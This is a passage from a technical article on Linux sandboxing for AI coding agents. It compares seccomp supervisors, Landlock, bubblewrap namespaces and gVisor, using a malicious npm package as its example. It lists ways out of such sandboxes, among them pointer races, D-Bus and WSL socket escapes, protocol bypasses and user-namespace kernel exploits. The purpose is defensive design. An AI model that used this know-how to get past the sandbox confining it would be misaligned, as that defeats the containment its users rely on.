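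If the supervisor answers "continue", the race returns, because the kernel reads the pointer again when it resumes the call, and another thread can switch the address after the supervisor has approved it. To avoid this, the supervisor can carry out the call itself. In Sandlock, an open-source sandbox for agents, the supervisor copies the address once and checks its own copy. According to Wang and Zheng, it then duplicates the program's socket with the `pidfd_getfd` system call and makes the connection using the address it checked. Changing the original address has no effect, because the kernel never reads it.

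The supervisor also has to confirm that the notification is still valid whenever it reads the process's memory, because the process might have exited and the kernel might have given its process ID to an unrelated process.

The agent's maker has to supply the program that decides whether to allow each call, as with Apple's new Endpoint Security function. Sending every file access through that program would be slow, and carrying out each kind of call correctly on another program's behalf takes a lot of code. Landlock exists partly so that the kernel can control file access without such a program.

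### Landlock's rules and layers

*Landlock* (Salaün, 2026), the kernel's guide for developers, explains how a process restricts itself with three system calls. The first, `landlock_create_ruleset`, creates a ruleset and declares which kinds of action it governs, such as reading files, deleting them or making TCP connections. The kernel will refuse actions of the declared kinds unless a rule allows them, and will leave all other kinds unrestricted, with one exception.

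The process then calls `landlock_add_rule` for each exception. To allow a folder, it opens the folder and passes the open handle to the kernel with a list of permitted actions, so the rule is attached to the folder itself rather than its path. Finally, the process calls `landlock_restrict_self` to enforce the ruleset. It cannot undo this, and every child it starts afterwards inherits the restriction. A harness normally starts a child process and restricts it before having it run the agent's command, so the harness itself stays unrestricted.

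When the confined command opens a file, the kernel first follows the path to the real file. Landlock then looks for a rule on that file or on a folder above it. This check does not depend on the text of the path, so the pointer race does not work. As under Seatbelt, files that were already open stay usable.

A Landlock rule on a folder covers everything below it, and no other rule can take part of that away, which makes rulesets easy to reason about. Landlock can allow `/home/ana/shop`, but it cannot allow `/home/ana` except for `.ssh`, an exception that Seatbelt can express in one line.

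A process restricted by Landlock can restrict itself further. Each new ruleset adds a layer, and the kernel permits an action only if every layer allows it. A test runner inside an agent's sandbox can therefore add its own limits, which it cannot do under Seatbelt. Landlock allows at most 16 layers. An agent that starts other agents, each confining its own commands, could reach this limit if every program in the chain adds a layer.

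Landlock applies some restrictions even when no rule specifies them. A confined process cannot use `ptrace`, the debugging interface, on processes outside its sandbox. Otherwise, a malicious package might attach to the developer's editor and act through it. A process with file restrictions also cannot mount disks or rearrange the folder tree, so tools that build containers may fail inside the sandbox.

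The guide also lists several families of calls that no Landlock rule can restrict, including `stat`, which reports a file's size and dates, and `chmod`, which changes who may use it. A package that cannot read an SSH key can still find out that the key exists, or change its permissions so that other users of the machine can read it. Salaün expects later versions to cover these calls.

### From files to namespaces in twelve versions

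Landlock first appeared in Linux 5.13 in 2021 and has gained features in small steps since. Each step has a version number, which a program can get from the kernel. The *landlock(7)* manual page matches versions 1 to 8 to kernel releases, and developers' messages provide dates for most of the later versions.

| Version | Kernel | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.13 | Running, reading, writing, creating and deleting files |
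| 2 | 5.19 | Moving and linking files between folders |
| 3 | 6.2 | Cutting files short |
| 4 | 6.7 | TCP ports, for outgoing connections and for listening |
| 5 | 6.10 | Special commands to devices |
| 6 | 6.12 | Signals to outside processes, and abstract sockets |
| 7 | 6.15 | Control over which refusals the kernel logs |
| 8 | 7.0 | Restricting all threads of a running program at once |
| 9 | 7.1 | Unix sockets that have a file path |
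| 10 | 7.2 | UDP ports, and silencing chosen log entries |
| 11 | 7.3 | Setting `no_new_privs` in the same call as the restriction |
| 12 | 7.4 (expected) | Administrator powers and the use of namespaces |

Versions 4, 6 and 9 matter a great deal for agents. Before version 4, Landlock could not restrict the network at all. Version 6 covers abstract sockets, which are Unix sockets with a name but no file. Before version 9, which Salaün (2026) described in *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.1-rc1*, Landlock could not stop a command from connecting to a Unix socket through its file path, so commands that could not read SSH keys could still connect to `ssh-agent`.

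Version 10 closed another route for stolen data to leave by adding rules for UDP, the protocol that normally carries DNS queries. These queries turn a host name into an address, and a hostile program can hide data in them. Cervesato (2026), in *[LTP] [PATCH v2] landlock08*, a message about an independent suite of kernel tests, confirms that the UDP rules came with Linux 7.2.

Version 12 addresses a risk to the kernel itself. Any user can normally create a user namespace, a private view of the system in which a process has administrator powers. Those powers apply only inside the namespace, but they let the process reach kernel code that ordinary programs never reach. *[PATCH v3 00/12] Landlock*, the July 2026 proposal for the version 12 rules, notes that the kernel has no permission check on creating user namespaces, so only Landlock would limit it. The proposal used version number 11, but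 another feature took that number. The rules appear in the October guide but not in the request for Linux 7.3, so they will most likely arrive with Linux 7.4, which was still in testing when Torvalds (2026) announced *Linux 7.4-rc2* on November 8.

A restriction can have holes regardless of the version number. TCP Fast Open, which opens a connection and sends data in one call, bypassed Landlock's TCP rules from their introduction. Matthieu Buffet, a contributor, fixed this in a July 2026 patch. Salaün's *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.2-rc1* (2026) contains a similar fix for signals, which could bypass their restriction through a mechanism that tells a program when data is ready. Before these fixes, both restrictions gave less protection than documented.

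### The example policy with both mechanisms

Landlock enforces most of the `npm install` policy. In this shortened C code, `allow_path` and `allow_port` each stand for a few lines that call `landlock_add_rule`, and the names for groups of rights are abbreviations too.

```
/* Refuse these kinds of action unless a rule allows them */
struct landlock_ruleset_attr attr = {
    .handled_access_fs  = ALL_FILE_RIGHTS,
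    .handled_access_net = LANDLOCK_ACCESS_NET_CONNECT_TCP |
                          LANDLOCK_ACCESS_NET_BIND_TCP,
    .scoped             = LANDLOCK_SCOPE_SIGNAL |
                          LANDLOCK_SCOPE_ABSTRACT_UNIX_SOCKET,
};
int rules = landlock_create_ruleset(&attr, sizeof(attr), 0);

/* The exceptions */
allow_path(rules, "/usr", READ_AND_RUN);
allow_path(rules, "/etc", READ);
allow_path(rules, "/home/ana/shop", READ_AND_RUN | WRITE);
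allow_path(rules, "/dev/null", READ_AND_WRITE_FILE);
allow_port(rules, 8080);           /* the egress proxy */

/* The process cannot undo this */
landlock_restrict_self(rules, LANDLOCK_RESTRICT_SELF_NO_NEW_PRIVS);
```

The SSH keys are out of reach because `/home/ana/.ssh` is not on the ruleset's list of allowed paths. Nothing else in Ana's home folder is on the list either, so if she installed Node.js there, as many developers do, npm won't start until she adds the Node.js folder. Allowing reads from `/` would also fix this, but it would expose the keys again.

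The network rule has a hole that only seccomp can close. Landlock's TCP rules apply to TCP sockets alone. They once caught some related protocols as well, including Multipath TCP, which spreads one connection over several network links. Salaün's guide describes that as an error that the developers have since corrected. But Multipath TCP falls back to ordinary TCP when the other side doesn't support it, so a malicious package could use it to reach almost any server on any port. The choice of protocol is a plain number in the `socket` call, so a filter can check it. In words, the filter does the following:

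```
processor type is not 64-bit x86         -> kill

socket(family, type, protocol):
  Unix socket                            -> allow
  internet socket, type is stream,
    and protocol is TCP or the default   -> allow
  anything else                          -> error

io_uring_setup                           -> error
every other call                         -> allow
```

The filter also blocks UDP and ping sockets, so the ruleset above doesn't need version 10's UDP rules. npm works without UDP here because the egress proxy looks up host names for it.

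Even together, the two mechanisms cannot express the whole policy.

| What the policy requires | Landlock | seccomp | Combined result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write only in the project folder | Yes for file contents, no for permissions and dates | Cannot tell folders apart | Nearly exact |
| Read no SSH keys | Yes, by leaving them off the list | No | Keys protected, but so is every other unlisted file |
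| Send all traffic through the proxy | Limits the port but not the machine | Limits the protocol | Too broad |
| Reach one registry by name | No | No | Not possible without a helper |

npm needs to change file permissions with `chmod` to make a package's commands executable, so a seccomp filter that blocks `chmod` everywhere would break some installations. The filter cannot block `chmod` only outside the project, because the system call receives the path as a pointer, which seccomp filters cannot follow.

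The proxy's port is a more serious problem. Seatbelt could restrict connections to port 8080 on the same machine, but a Landlock rule for port 8080 allows connections to that port on any machine, including an attacker's server. Choosing an obscure port doesn't help, because the malicious package can read it from npm's proxy settings. With only seccomp and Landlock, an agent maker has to either block the network completely, as Codex did by default, or allow connections to one port on any machine. Forcing traffic through the proxy requires either a network namespace, which tools such as bubblewrap can set up, or a supervisor that checks each destination.

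### Sandlock's split between kernel and supervisor

Sandlock, which Wang and Zheng presented in May 2026, uses a supervisor only for system calls that it can't judge until the command runs, such as a connection whose address must be checked. Restrictions known before the command starts, such as those on readable folders, TCP ports and banned system calls, become Landlock rules or seccomp filters that the kernel enforces alone. If neither the kernel nor the supervisor can decide safely, Sandlock refuses the operation. It requires Landlock version 6 or later and will not start on an older kernel.

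A Sandlock policy can allow access to the package registry by name. Sandlock looks up the address of each permitted host once, at the start, and uses it for the rest of the run, so an attacker cannot redirect the name later. It doesn't accept wildcards, so the user has to list each host. A fixed address may stop working, or may give access to other sites that share it. For finer control, Sandlock can send web traffic through its own proxy, which checks the method, host and path of each request. With encrypted traffic, this works only if the confined program accepts a certificate that lets the proxy decrypt it.

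The supervisor can also tighten the policy partway through, for example between installing packages and testing the project. When a command starts a new program, Sandlock calls a function supplied by the harness. If that program is the test runner, the function can withdraw network access for the rest of the run. To read the new program's arguments safely, Sandlock freezes every thread and process that could alter them. If it cannot freeze them, it blocks the program from starting.

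Wang and Zheng warn against using this function to ban tools by name. A hostile program can rename `curl` or include its own copy of the code. The function is useful for detecting when the work has entered a new phase, while the kernel's rules confine the program.

Sandlock can also capture a command's changes to files in a separate folder, so the user can inspect them before keeping or discarding them. It can also split a task into stages connected by pipes, with different limits on each. For example, one stage could read private data without network access, while another could use the network without access to the data. This reduces the danger of prompt injection, but a hijacked stage still controls what it sends down the pipe.

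#### What the measurements cover

Wang and Zheng tested Sandlock on a laptop-class processor with 8 GB of memory and Linux 6.18. They measured start-up time by running `/bin/echo`, a program that prints its input, twenty times and taking the median. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds. Starting the same program in a new Docker container took roughly 44 times as long as under Sandlock. An agent may run dozens of commands a minute, so the difference is noticeable if each command gets its own container, but it shrinks if the agent keeps one container open for a whole session.

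To measure speed during a run, they sent 100,000 requests from 50 simultaneous clients to Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory.

| Measure | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write requests per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | about 76% of the unsandboxed rate |
| Read requests per second | 73,900 | 74,200 | about 76% of the unsandboxed rate |
| Time within which 99% of requests finish | 0.49 ms | 0.51 ms | about three times as long |

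The Redis result is real, but Redis is an easy case for Sandlock. A database server opens its listening socket once and then mostly reads and writes on existing connections, so it rarely involves the supervisor. In another test, programs exchanged short messages and the supervisor had to handle each one. The median round trip rose from 20 to 55 microseconds, while Docker matched the unsandboxed time. The extra 35 microseconds is negligible next to a language model call, which takes at least a tenth of a second. The paper gives no timing for a test that would be more relevant to coding agents than Redis, a large npm install with file capture switched on, where the supervisor would handle every file that npm opens.

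The security tests are small too. Sandlock passed all ten checks, such as blocking a read outside the permitted folders and a connection to an unlisted host. The checks show that the rules work when a program behaves predictably, but nobody in the study tried to break out of the sandbox. Python, Node.js, `make` and `pytest` ran unmodified once the sandbox allowed their temporary folders, and the paper leaves a broader compatibility study for later. Wang works for Multikernel Technologies, whose code repository hosts Sandlock, so an outside evaluation would be more convincing.

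Wang and Zheng say that Sandlock does not protect against kernel flaws, side channels (leaks through timing and similar traces), or deliberate attempts to exhaust the kernel's resources. Its memory limit counts the address space a program requests, which works against careless code but less well against a determined attacker. It can discard changes to files but cannot take back data already sent over the network. They recommend a microVM instead for running strangers' hostile code on a shared server.

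Sandlock also adds about 7,000 lines of Rust, much of which reads data that an attacker may control. A bug in the supervisor could let a command bypass the checks that Landlock and seccomp cannot make on their own.

### Who maintains the two mechanisms

seccomp owes its present form to Google. Will Drewry, an engineer there, wrote the filtering system, which entered Linux in 2012, and Google's Chrome browser was among its first users. Kees Cook, a kernel security developer also long employed by Google, has maintained it for years. Docker and Android depend on it as well. If a change broke seccomp, it would break products with billions of users, and this probably protects agent makers better than any promise made to them would.

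Void Linux's *seccomp*, a copy of the manual page, notes that the standard C library still has no function for the seccomp system call, so programs have to make the call through a general-purpose function. Most developers use a separate library that generates the filter for them.

Landlock depends more on one person, Mickaël Salaün, who designed it and still maintains it. The copyright lines in the kernel's source for *Landlock* name him, ANSSI (the French government's cybersecurity agency) for 2019 and 2020, and Microsoft for 2021 and 2022. A mailing list for one patch, Buffet (2024), in *landlock*, includes Günther Noack at a Google address and two developers at Huawei addresses. These records show who has paid for the work, but they don't commit any of these organisations to pay for it in future.

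Landlock is growing quickly but is still small enough for one person to read. In August, Salaün (2026), in *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.3-rc1*, asked Torvalds to accept 34 changes, of which he had written 20 and Noack seven. Automated tests covered 91.6% of Landlock's 2,571 lines of code. In February, before the changes that Salaün (2026) listed in *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.0-rc1*, it had 1,933 lines. Landlock's newsletter also reports updates to the project's Rust and Go libraries, which make the system calls so agent developers don't have to write them by hand.

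Progress on a particular feature can still be slow. Buffet sent the second version of his UDP rules in December 2024, and they reached the kernel in June 2026. During those eighteen months, an agent maker who needed to block UDP had to use seccomp or a namespace.

### The rule against breaking programs

For decades, Torvalds has enforced a rule that a new Linux kernel must not break a program that worked on an older one. If a change breaks a program and a user reports it, developers are expected to fix or withdraw the change, even if the program relied on something they never meant to support. The rule covers the interface between programs and the kernel, including the seccomp and Landlock system calls. A harness that used Landlock in 2021 should therefore still run on Linux 7.3.

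Apple makes no such promise about custom Seatbelt profiles. Agent makers have no contract or support line for Linux either, but its kernel developers have a public norm and a long record of following it.

According to Landlock's guide, programs must declare the kinds of action they restrict, so that a system update can never make an existing sandbox stricter and break the program inside it. This also means that an update does not make the sandbox safer. A harness written for Landlock version 4 leaves UDP open on a kernel that supports version 10, because its ruleset never mentions UDP. A user with the newest kernel may still have only the protection of 2024 until the agent's maker revises the ruleset.

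The developers sometimes change behaviour to correct a mistake. They publish these corrections in a list that programs can query, which had four entries in October 2026. One of them changes the permission that some sandboxed programs need to create special marker files for layered folders. Salaün advises nearly all application developers to ignore the list, because a program that switches off its sandbox when a correction is missing is less safe than one that accepts a small flaw.

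The rule also covers only the kernel. In 2021 the GNU C library, which most Linux programs use, began creating threads with a newer system call, `clone3`. Docker's standard seccomp filter refused that call with an error the library did not handle, and programs in new containers failed on older versions of Docker. The failures came from an outdated list of permitted calls, not from a kernel change that broke the rule. Agent makers who write strict filters face the same maintenance work as those who write strict Seatbelt profiles.

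The rule also doesn't require anyone to switch Landlock on. The companies and volunteers who package Linux decide whether to build it into their kernels and whether to enable it at start-up. Salaün's guide shows how to add it to the start-up settings, which takes administrator rights. Using Landlock once it is on doesn't require those rights, but an agent cannot turn it on where it is switched off.

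## Linux namespaces and bubblewrap

A namespace gives a process a private version of something the kernel manages, such as the folder tree or the network, with the forbidden parts missing. Landlock and seccomp instead block requests. Claude Code and Codex now confine shell commands on Linux with bubblewrap, a small tool that builds sandboxes from namespaces. Codex relied on Landlock until version 0.115.0, when OpenAI made bubblewrap the default.

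### Private views of one kernel

Linux man-pages' *namespaces(7)* lists eight kinds of namespace. A sandbox for an agent mainly uses five of them.

| Namespace | What becomes private | Effect on an agent's command |
|---|---|---|
| Mount | The folder tree | It can open only the files that the harness put in the tree |
| PID | Process numbers | It cannot list or stop the developer's other programs |
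| Network | Network devices, addresses and ports | It starts without any outside connection |
| IPC | Shared memory and message queues | It cannot use them to exchange data with outside programs |
| User | User IDs and administrator powers | It can hold powers that count only inside the namespace |

Creating most types of namespace takes administrator rights, but since Linux 3.8, released in 2013, any process can create a user namespace. According to the Linux man-pages' *user_namespaces(7)*, the process can then rearrange its own folder tree and configure its own network, but it cannot load a kernel module or mount a real disk. It also doesn't gain access to other users' files, because the kernel checks file permissions against its original user ID.

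bubblewrap uses this exception to build a sandbox without administrator rights:

1. It asks the kernel for a user namespace and the other namespaces together. The kernel creates the user namespace first, which gives bubblewrap the power to set up the rest.
2. In the new mount namespace, it starts with an empty folder tree held in memory.
3. It adds folders from the real disk with bind mounts, which make an existing folder appear in a second place, either writable or read-only.
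4. It makes the new tree the root, detaches the old one, gives up its powers and starts the command.

After the last step, the sandboxed process has no path to any file that bubblewrap left out. The harness determines which files those are through the arguments it passes to bubblewrap. Bubblewrap's README warns that the tool is not a ready-made sandbox and that these arguments alone determine how much protection it provides.

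### The example policy as a command

The options below come from Arch Linux's *BWRAP(1)*, a copy of the tool's manual. Text after a `#` is a comment.

```
sandbox=(
  --ro-bind / /                 # show the whole disk, read-only
  --dev /dev                    # basic devices such as /dev/null
  --proc /proc                  # list only the sandbox's processes
  --tmpfs /tmp --tmpfs /run     # hide other programs' sockets

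  # Write only in the project folder
  --bind /home/ana/shop /home/ana/shop
  --tmpfs /home/ana/.npm        # npm's cache, discarded afterwards

  # Read no SSH keys: cover the folder with an empty one
  --tmpfs /home/ana/.ssh

  # Use no network except a socket to the egress proxy
  --unshare-net
  --bind /tmp/egress.sock /run/egress.sock

  # Hide other processes and forbid further user namespaces
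  --unshare-user --unshare-pid --unshare-ipc --disable-userns

  --new-session                 # cut the link to the terminal
  --die-with-parent             # stop if the harness stops
)
bwrap "${sandbox[@]}" relay-then-run npm install
```

bubblewrap applies the file options in order, so a later mount can cover part of an earlier one. Each `--tmpfs` puts an empty folder, held in memory, on top of the real one. npm can therefore use its normal cache location without changing the disk, and Ana doesn't have to move the cache into the project.

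The empty `/tmp` and `/run` hide the Unix sockets usually kept in those folders, including those of `ssh-agent`, Docker and D-Bus, the message system of Linux desktops. A read-only mount stops a command from changing a socket file but not from connecting to it. According to bubblewrap's README, a sandboxed program that can reach D-Bus can get systemd, the service that starts other programs, to run commands outside the sandbox.

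Bubblewrap's `--new-session` option prevents a sandboxed command from inserting keystrokes into the terminal it was started from. Without this option, the user's own shell can run those keystrokes outside the sandbox.

### From the sandbox to the proxy

The new network namespace contains only a loopback device, the internal connection that programs on one machine use to reach each other. The egress proxy runs outside, so npm cannot reach it over the network. But a Unix socket with a file path belongs to the folder tree, and a bind mount can bring it into the sandbox. In the example, `relay-then-run` stands for a small helper that the harness supplies. A request then travels as follows:

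1. npm connects to `localhost:8080`, as its proxy settings instruct.
2. The helper accepts the connection inside the sandbox and passes the data to `/run/egress.sock`.
3. A second relay, outside the sandbox, takes the data from the socket and passes it to the proxy.
4. The proxy checks the destination's name and either connects to the registry or refuses.

Codex has a built-in relay of this kind, while Claude Code uses `socat`, a general-purpose relay program that Linux users install along with bubblewrap. A malicious package that ignores the proxy settings has no other network connection, whatever protocol it uses, which closes the gap left by Landlock's port rule.

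Namespaces do not limit which system calls a command can make, so agents add seccomp. Socket files may exist in places the harness does not cover, such as a folder in the user's home. The Codex documentation hosted by Mintlify describes a filter that, once the relay is running, stops the user's command from creating new Unix sockets. The relay must start first because it needs one itself. The filter may break tools whose own processes communicate through Unix sockets.

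Windows Subsystem for Linux, which runs Linux programs on a Windows machine, lets a Linux command start a Windows program by passing the request to Windows over a Unix socket. A sandboxed command could use this socket to escape the Linux sandbox by launching a Windows program. Anthropic notes that Claude Code's sandbox blocks the socket, so sandboxed commands cannot start `cmd.exe`.

### Hiding a file and refusing access to it

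A malicious package cannot read Ana's SSH key under either Landlock or bubblewrap, but Landlock still lets it find out that the key exists and change its permissions. Under bubblewrap, the path leads to an empty folder, so the package can do neither. Read-only mounts also block `chmod` everywhere outside the project, so they enforce the policy's write rule exactly for files on disk. Because later mounts cover earlier ones, bubblewrap can show the whole home folder except `.ssh`, which Landlock cannot do.

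Landlock has separate rights for creating, deleting and running files, whereas bubblewrap can only make a folder writable, read-only or absent. Bubblewrap also needs a definite path for each mount, so it cannot hide every file called `.env` wherever one may appear, although a Seatbelt pattern could. When a project does not yet have a Codex configuration folder, Codex works around this limit by mounting `/dev/null` at the missing path so that a command cannot create the folder.

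Hiding files can also mislead a well-behaved agent. When Landlock refuses access, the agent gets a permission error and can ask the user about it. But if bubblewrap hides Ana's keys, the agent finds an empty folder, so it may conclude that she has no key and generate a new one. The command succeeds, but the new key disappears when the sandbox closes. A harness can reduce this confusion by telling the model which folders are hidden.

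A harness can use both bubblewrap and Landlock, but bubblewrap has to build the folder tree first because Landlock's file restrictions prevent a process from mounting anything.

### The dispute over user namespaces

bubblewrap gives up its administrator powers before the agent's command starts. But every other program on the machine can obtain the same powers, and the kernel code they open up has had many flaws, most of all in nf_tables, the kernel's firewall code. In the usual attack, an ordinary program creates a user namespace and a network namespace, which makes it the administrator of its own private network. It then sends the firewall code a malformed rule that corrupts the kernel's memory and takes over the real machine.

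Edera's *User Namespaces Are Not a Security Boundary* counts more than 40 kernel vulnerabilities from 2020 to 2025 that required user namespaces or became much easier to exploit with them. Eighteen were in the firewall code. Edera also tried 40 kernel operations from an unprivileged container on Linux 6.18 and could reach eight without user namespaces and 27 with them. Ubuntu cites a Google report in which 44% of the exploits Google had seen needed unprivileged user namespaces.

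In September 2026, researchers published four more flaws that let an ordinary user gain full control of a Linux machine, with working exploits for Fedora and Ubuntu. Exploiting three of them requires user namespaces or network administrator privileges, according to OpenNET's *Опасные уязвимости в ядре Linux, KVM, Exim, Unbound, Ghostscript и Suricata* (2026), a Russian news report.

Edera sells a competing way to isolate containers, and a count of reachable operations is weak evidence of how dangerous each one is. The list of vulnerabilities is harder to dismiss, but Edera's argument is mainly about servers that strangers share. Edera accepts that the trade-off might work on a machine with a single tenant, as is the case for most developers running an agent on a laptop.

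Defenders of user namespaces answer that sandboxes depend on them. In *Linux*, a mailing list message, Obenour (2024) replied to a user who had asked Debian to disable user namespaces again and complained that it would not. Obenour objected that disabling them would harm sandboxing on Linux desktops. Browsers use user namespaces to confine web pages. Flatpak, a system for distributing desktop applications, also uses them when it runs those applications under bubblewrap.

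The older alternative was to install bubblewrap setuid root, so that it runs with full administrator rights no matter who starts it. This approach also has a poor security record. McVittie (2026), in *bubblewrap CVE-2026-41163*, reports a flaw that let a local user misuse the privileged part of the setup, and lists two earlier vulnerabilities, from 2016 and 2020. All three mattered only where bubblewrap was setuid.

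The figures also describe what programs outside a sandbox can do. With `--disable-userns`, a command inside bubblewrap cannot create another user namespace, and so cannot use one to reach the firewall code. The option is off by default, so a harness has to set it. An administrator who disables user namespaces altogether protects the machine from this kind of attack, but also removes the sandbox around whatever the agent downloads.

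Linux distributions have treated user namespaces differently. Debian and Red Hat Enterprise Linux used to restrict them, but according to McVittie both have installed bubblewrap without setuid since Debian 11 and Red Hat 8. Debian had written a switch to disable user namespaces, which the mainline kernel never adopted. According to Cloudflare, critics of a similar patch objected that its setting could not distinguish between applications. In *capabilities*, a May 2024 exchange between kernel developers, one thought such patches were long gone, and another replied that almost all distributions still had one, though they left user namespaces enabled by default.

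Apptainer, a container software project, advises administrators to keep user namespaces but disable network namespaces, because almost all recent exploits combined the two (*Disabling network namespaces*, 2024). That is probably good advice for most software, but disabling network namespaces would remove the feature that forces an agent's traffic through the proxy.

### Ubuntu's restriction

Ubuntu restricts user namespaces program by program, using AppArmor, a part of the kernel that applies a written profile to a program according to its path. Ubuntu 23.10 introduced the restriction as an option in October 2023, and Ubuntu 24.04 turned it on by default in April 2024. A program without a suitable profile then receives a default one. According to an explanation that Johansen (2024) quotes in *Linux*, the default profile denies the program administrator powers inside the namespace. bubblewrap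 needs those powers to mount folders and start the loopback device, so it fails.

Ubuntu wrote profiles for Chrome, Firefox and other well-known programs, but warned that its list might never be complete. OMG! Ubuntu (2024) reported that some applications stopped running, including Wike, a Wikipedia reader, which failed with a bubblewrap error. Ubuntu had deliberately left bubblewrap off the list. Launchpad's *Enable unprivileged user namespace restrictions by default* explains that `bwrap` can launch any program in a new user namespace, so exempting it would let any program bypass the restriction.

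Qualys, a security company, still found three ways to bypass the restriction. One was to use an exempted program that can run arbitrary code, such as the BusyBox shell, which Ubuntu installs by default. Ubuntu's security team replied in *Understanding AppArmor User Namespace Restriction* that imperfect protection is better than none. That is reasonable for an application that cannot start a shell, but malware running under the user's account often can start one.

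The restriction also stopped parts of Ubuntu's own desktop from creating their sandboxes in the live images that people use to try Ubuntu. Ubuntu's developers switched it off in those images in September 2025, according to Launchpad's *Cannot unshare userns in livecd*. Ubuntu 26.04 tightened the restriction by enabling a setting that stops unconfined programs from switching to a more permissive profile. A participant in the forum thread *Issues in Ubuntu 26.04* says that this setting breaks nearly every container manager that relies on user namespaces, and that no other distribution enables it.

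### Codex and Claude Code on restricted systems

Codex came with its own copy of bubblewrap so that it would behave the same on every distribution. On Ubuntu, the bundled copy failed while the installed copy worked, because the AppArmor profile that had been added for bubblewrap covered only `/usr/bin/bwrap`. OpenAI changed Codex to prefer the system's copy. At startup, Codex now tries to create a small sandbox and looks for known error messages, as OpenAI describes in the notes to that change, and it warns the user if the test fails.

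Ubuntu 25.04 includes the profile, but on 24.04 the user has to install it, and OpenAI and Anthropic recommend different ones. OpenAI's recommended profile lets `bwrap` set up its namespaces but denies administrator powers to the programs it starts. Anthropic's leaves `bwrap` unconfined and allows it to create user namespaces, the kind of exemption that Ubuntu's security team describes as an easy bypass. Ana's agent gets a working sandbox with either profile, but Anthropic's gives up more of her protection against other programs. As a last resort, OpenAI suggests a command that turns off the restriction for the whole machine.

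Where bubblewrap is missing or blocked, Claude Code fails open unless an administrator sets `failIfUnavailable`.

Many teams run agents inside Docker, whose default seccomp filter blocks the creation of user namespaces. Claude Code's `enableWeakerNestedSandbox` setting lets its sandbox work in Docker without privileged namespaces. Anthropic warns that the setting weakens security considerably and should be used only where something else isolates the agent.

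Some containers allow the namespaces but block the fresh process list that `--proc` mounts. Codex can skip that step with an option OpenAI documents as `--no-proc`. A command can then see the container's other processes and their command lines, which sometimes include a password.

Codex also has an external sandbox mode, in which it relies on the container and applies no limits of its own. The agent can then access every file in the container. The container still protects the developer's machine, but nothing separates the project from credentials stored beside it, and `.git` is no longer read-only. If Ana copied an SSH key into the container so that the agent could fetch private code, a malicious package can read it.

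### Who maintains bubblewrap

bubblewrap grew out of Flatpak's sandboxing code and is small, at about 4,500 lines of C. Alexander Larsson, who created Flatpak, published bubblewrap's *Release 0.11.2* in April 2026. Simon McVittie, a Debian developer at the consultancy Collabora, announces its security fixes and contributes code.

Bubblewrap's development has been uneven. Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects, recorded 152 open issues in May 2025 and no code changes since the previous October. Bubblewrap then had three releases between March and August 2026. The March release was mostly small fixes by several contributors. According to the release notes, one of them repaired the project's automated tests, which a newer version of Ubuntu had broken by restricting user namespaces.

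Bubblewrap 0.12.0, released in August, fixed a flaw in every earlier version. McVittie (2026) reports in *bubblewrap 0.12.0 fixes writes outside sandbox* that bubblewrap could follow a symbolic link while setting up a sandbox and create a file outside it. The attack worked only during setup, with the user's own rights, and the attacker needed control of the folders that bubblewrap was assembling. McVittie names Flatpak as affected. An agent harness that has bubblewrap create mount points in a project folder may also have been exposed, because the folder can contain a stranger's links. Debian prepared the new version for Debian 13 the same week.

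The release also added the `--not-a-security-boundary` flag, which lets bubblewrap continue when some setup steps fail. It suits programs that only need a different folder layout, and an agent's harness should never use it. Version 0.12.0 removed setuid support, partly because, according to the release notes, basically all modern distributions now support unprivileged user namespaces "to some extent". Where a distribution blocks them, ordinary users can no longer fall back on setuid to build a sandbox with bubblewrap.

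## gVisor and its user-space kernel

A command inside bubblewrap still sends its system calls to the host kernel, and a bug in any permitted call could let the command take control of the whole machine. Google's open-source gVisor removes that direct contact by running a second kernel, the Sentry, as an ordinary program that answers the command's system calls. Docker and similar tools start gVisor through `runsc`, its container runtime (the program that sets up and starts a container).

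### Opening one file

Suppose an agent runs `cat README.md` in a gVisor container. `cat` runs directly on the processor until it needs the file. Then:

1. `cat` makes the `openat` call. A seccomp filter traps it, and the host kernel sends the process a signal instead of opening anything.
2. The signal starts a handler that gVisor placed inside the process. The handler writes the details of the call into memory that it shares with the Sentry.
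3. The Sentry looks up the path in its own folder tree and finds that the file is in a folder on the real disk.
4. The Sentry makes an `openat` call of its own, and the host kernel opens the file.
5. The Sentry records the open file in its own table and gives `cat` a number for it, as Linux would.

The host kernel never reads the path in `cat`'s memory, so a hostile package gains nothing by switching the path after a check.

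The Sentry can open very little in step 4. Before the command starts, a helper process called the Gofer opens each folder the container may use and passes the open handles to the Sentry. According to gVisor's *Filesystem*, the Sentry can work only inside those folders, and a seccomp filter makes it use a flag that guards against symbolic links.

The Gofer used to carry out every file operation. According to gVisor (2023), Google's internal sandboxes needed files from remote storage, and the developers did not want to give the credentials to a sandbox that might be compromised. For files on a local disk, going through the Gofer mostly just slowed access, so in 2023 they let the Sentry open files directly. This required loosening the Sentry's system-call filter and giving it the Gofer's power to override file permissions. An operator who expects attacks on the Sentry can restore the stricter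 arrangement with `--directfs=false`, but file access will be slower.

The Sentry handles many system calls without the host. If `cat` requests its process ID, the Sentry reads it from its own process list. The Sentry also has its own memory management and network stack. When it needs the host, a filter restricts it to a short list of host system calls, 84 in the setup that Andronchik and Lokhmakov examined.

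A malicious package would have to exploit the Sentry and then the host kernel to take over the machine. gVisor's developers point out that the two share no code, and that Go prevents the memory errors behind most kernel exploits. The firewall attacks described earlier would fail because the package would get its user namespace from the Sentry. Its administrator powers would apply only to the Sentry's own network stack, and its malformed rule would never reach the host's firewall code. gVisor does not protect against attacks on the processor, such as Spectre, which leaks data through timing.

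### Three ways to catch a call

gVisor's developers have written three mechanisms for catching system calls, which they call platforms.

| Platform | How it catches a call | Cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| systrap | A seccomp trap and a signal, as in the steps above | Moderate, and the same inside a virtual machine | Default since mid-2023 |
| KVM | The processor's virtualization hardware, through Linux's built-in hypervisor | Low on a physical machine, high inside a virtual one | Supported |
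| ptrace | Linux's debugging interface | Very high | No longer supported |

Even with systrap, sending a signal for each system call is slow. *Releasing Systrap* (Bogomolov, 2023) describes a shortcut for Intel and AMD processors, where programs often make system calls with the same seven-byte pair of instructions. After handling one call from such a pair, gVisor can overwrite the pair with a seven-byte jump to its own code. Later calls from that place in the program skip both the filter and the signal. gVisor had no such shortcut for ARM processors in 2023.

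gVisor's *Platform Guide* recommends KVM on physical machines and systrap inside virtual ones. Cloud customers usually rent virtual machines, so most agents there will do better with systrap.

### The example policy around the sandbox

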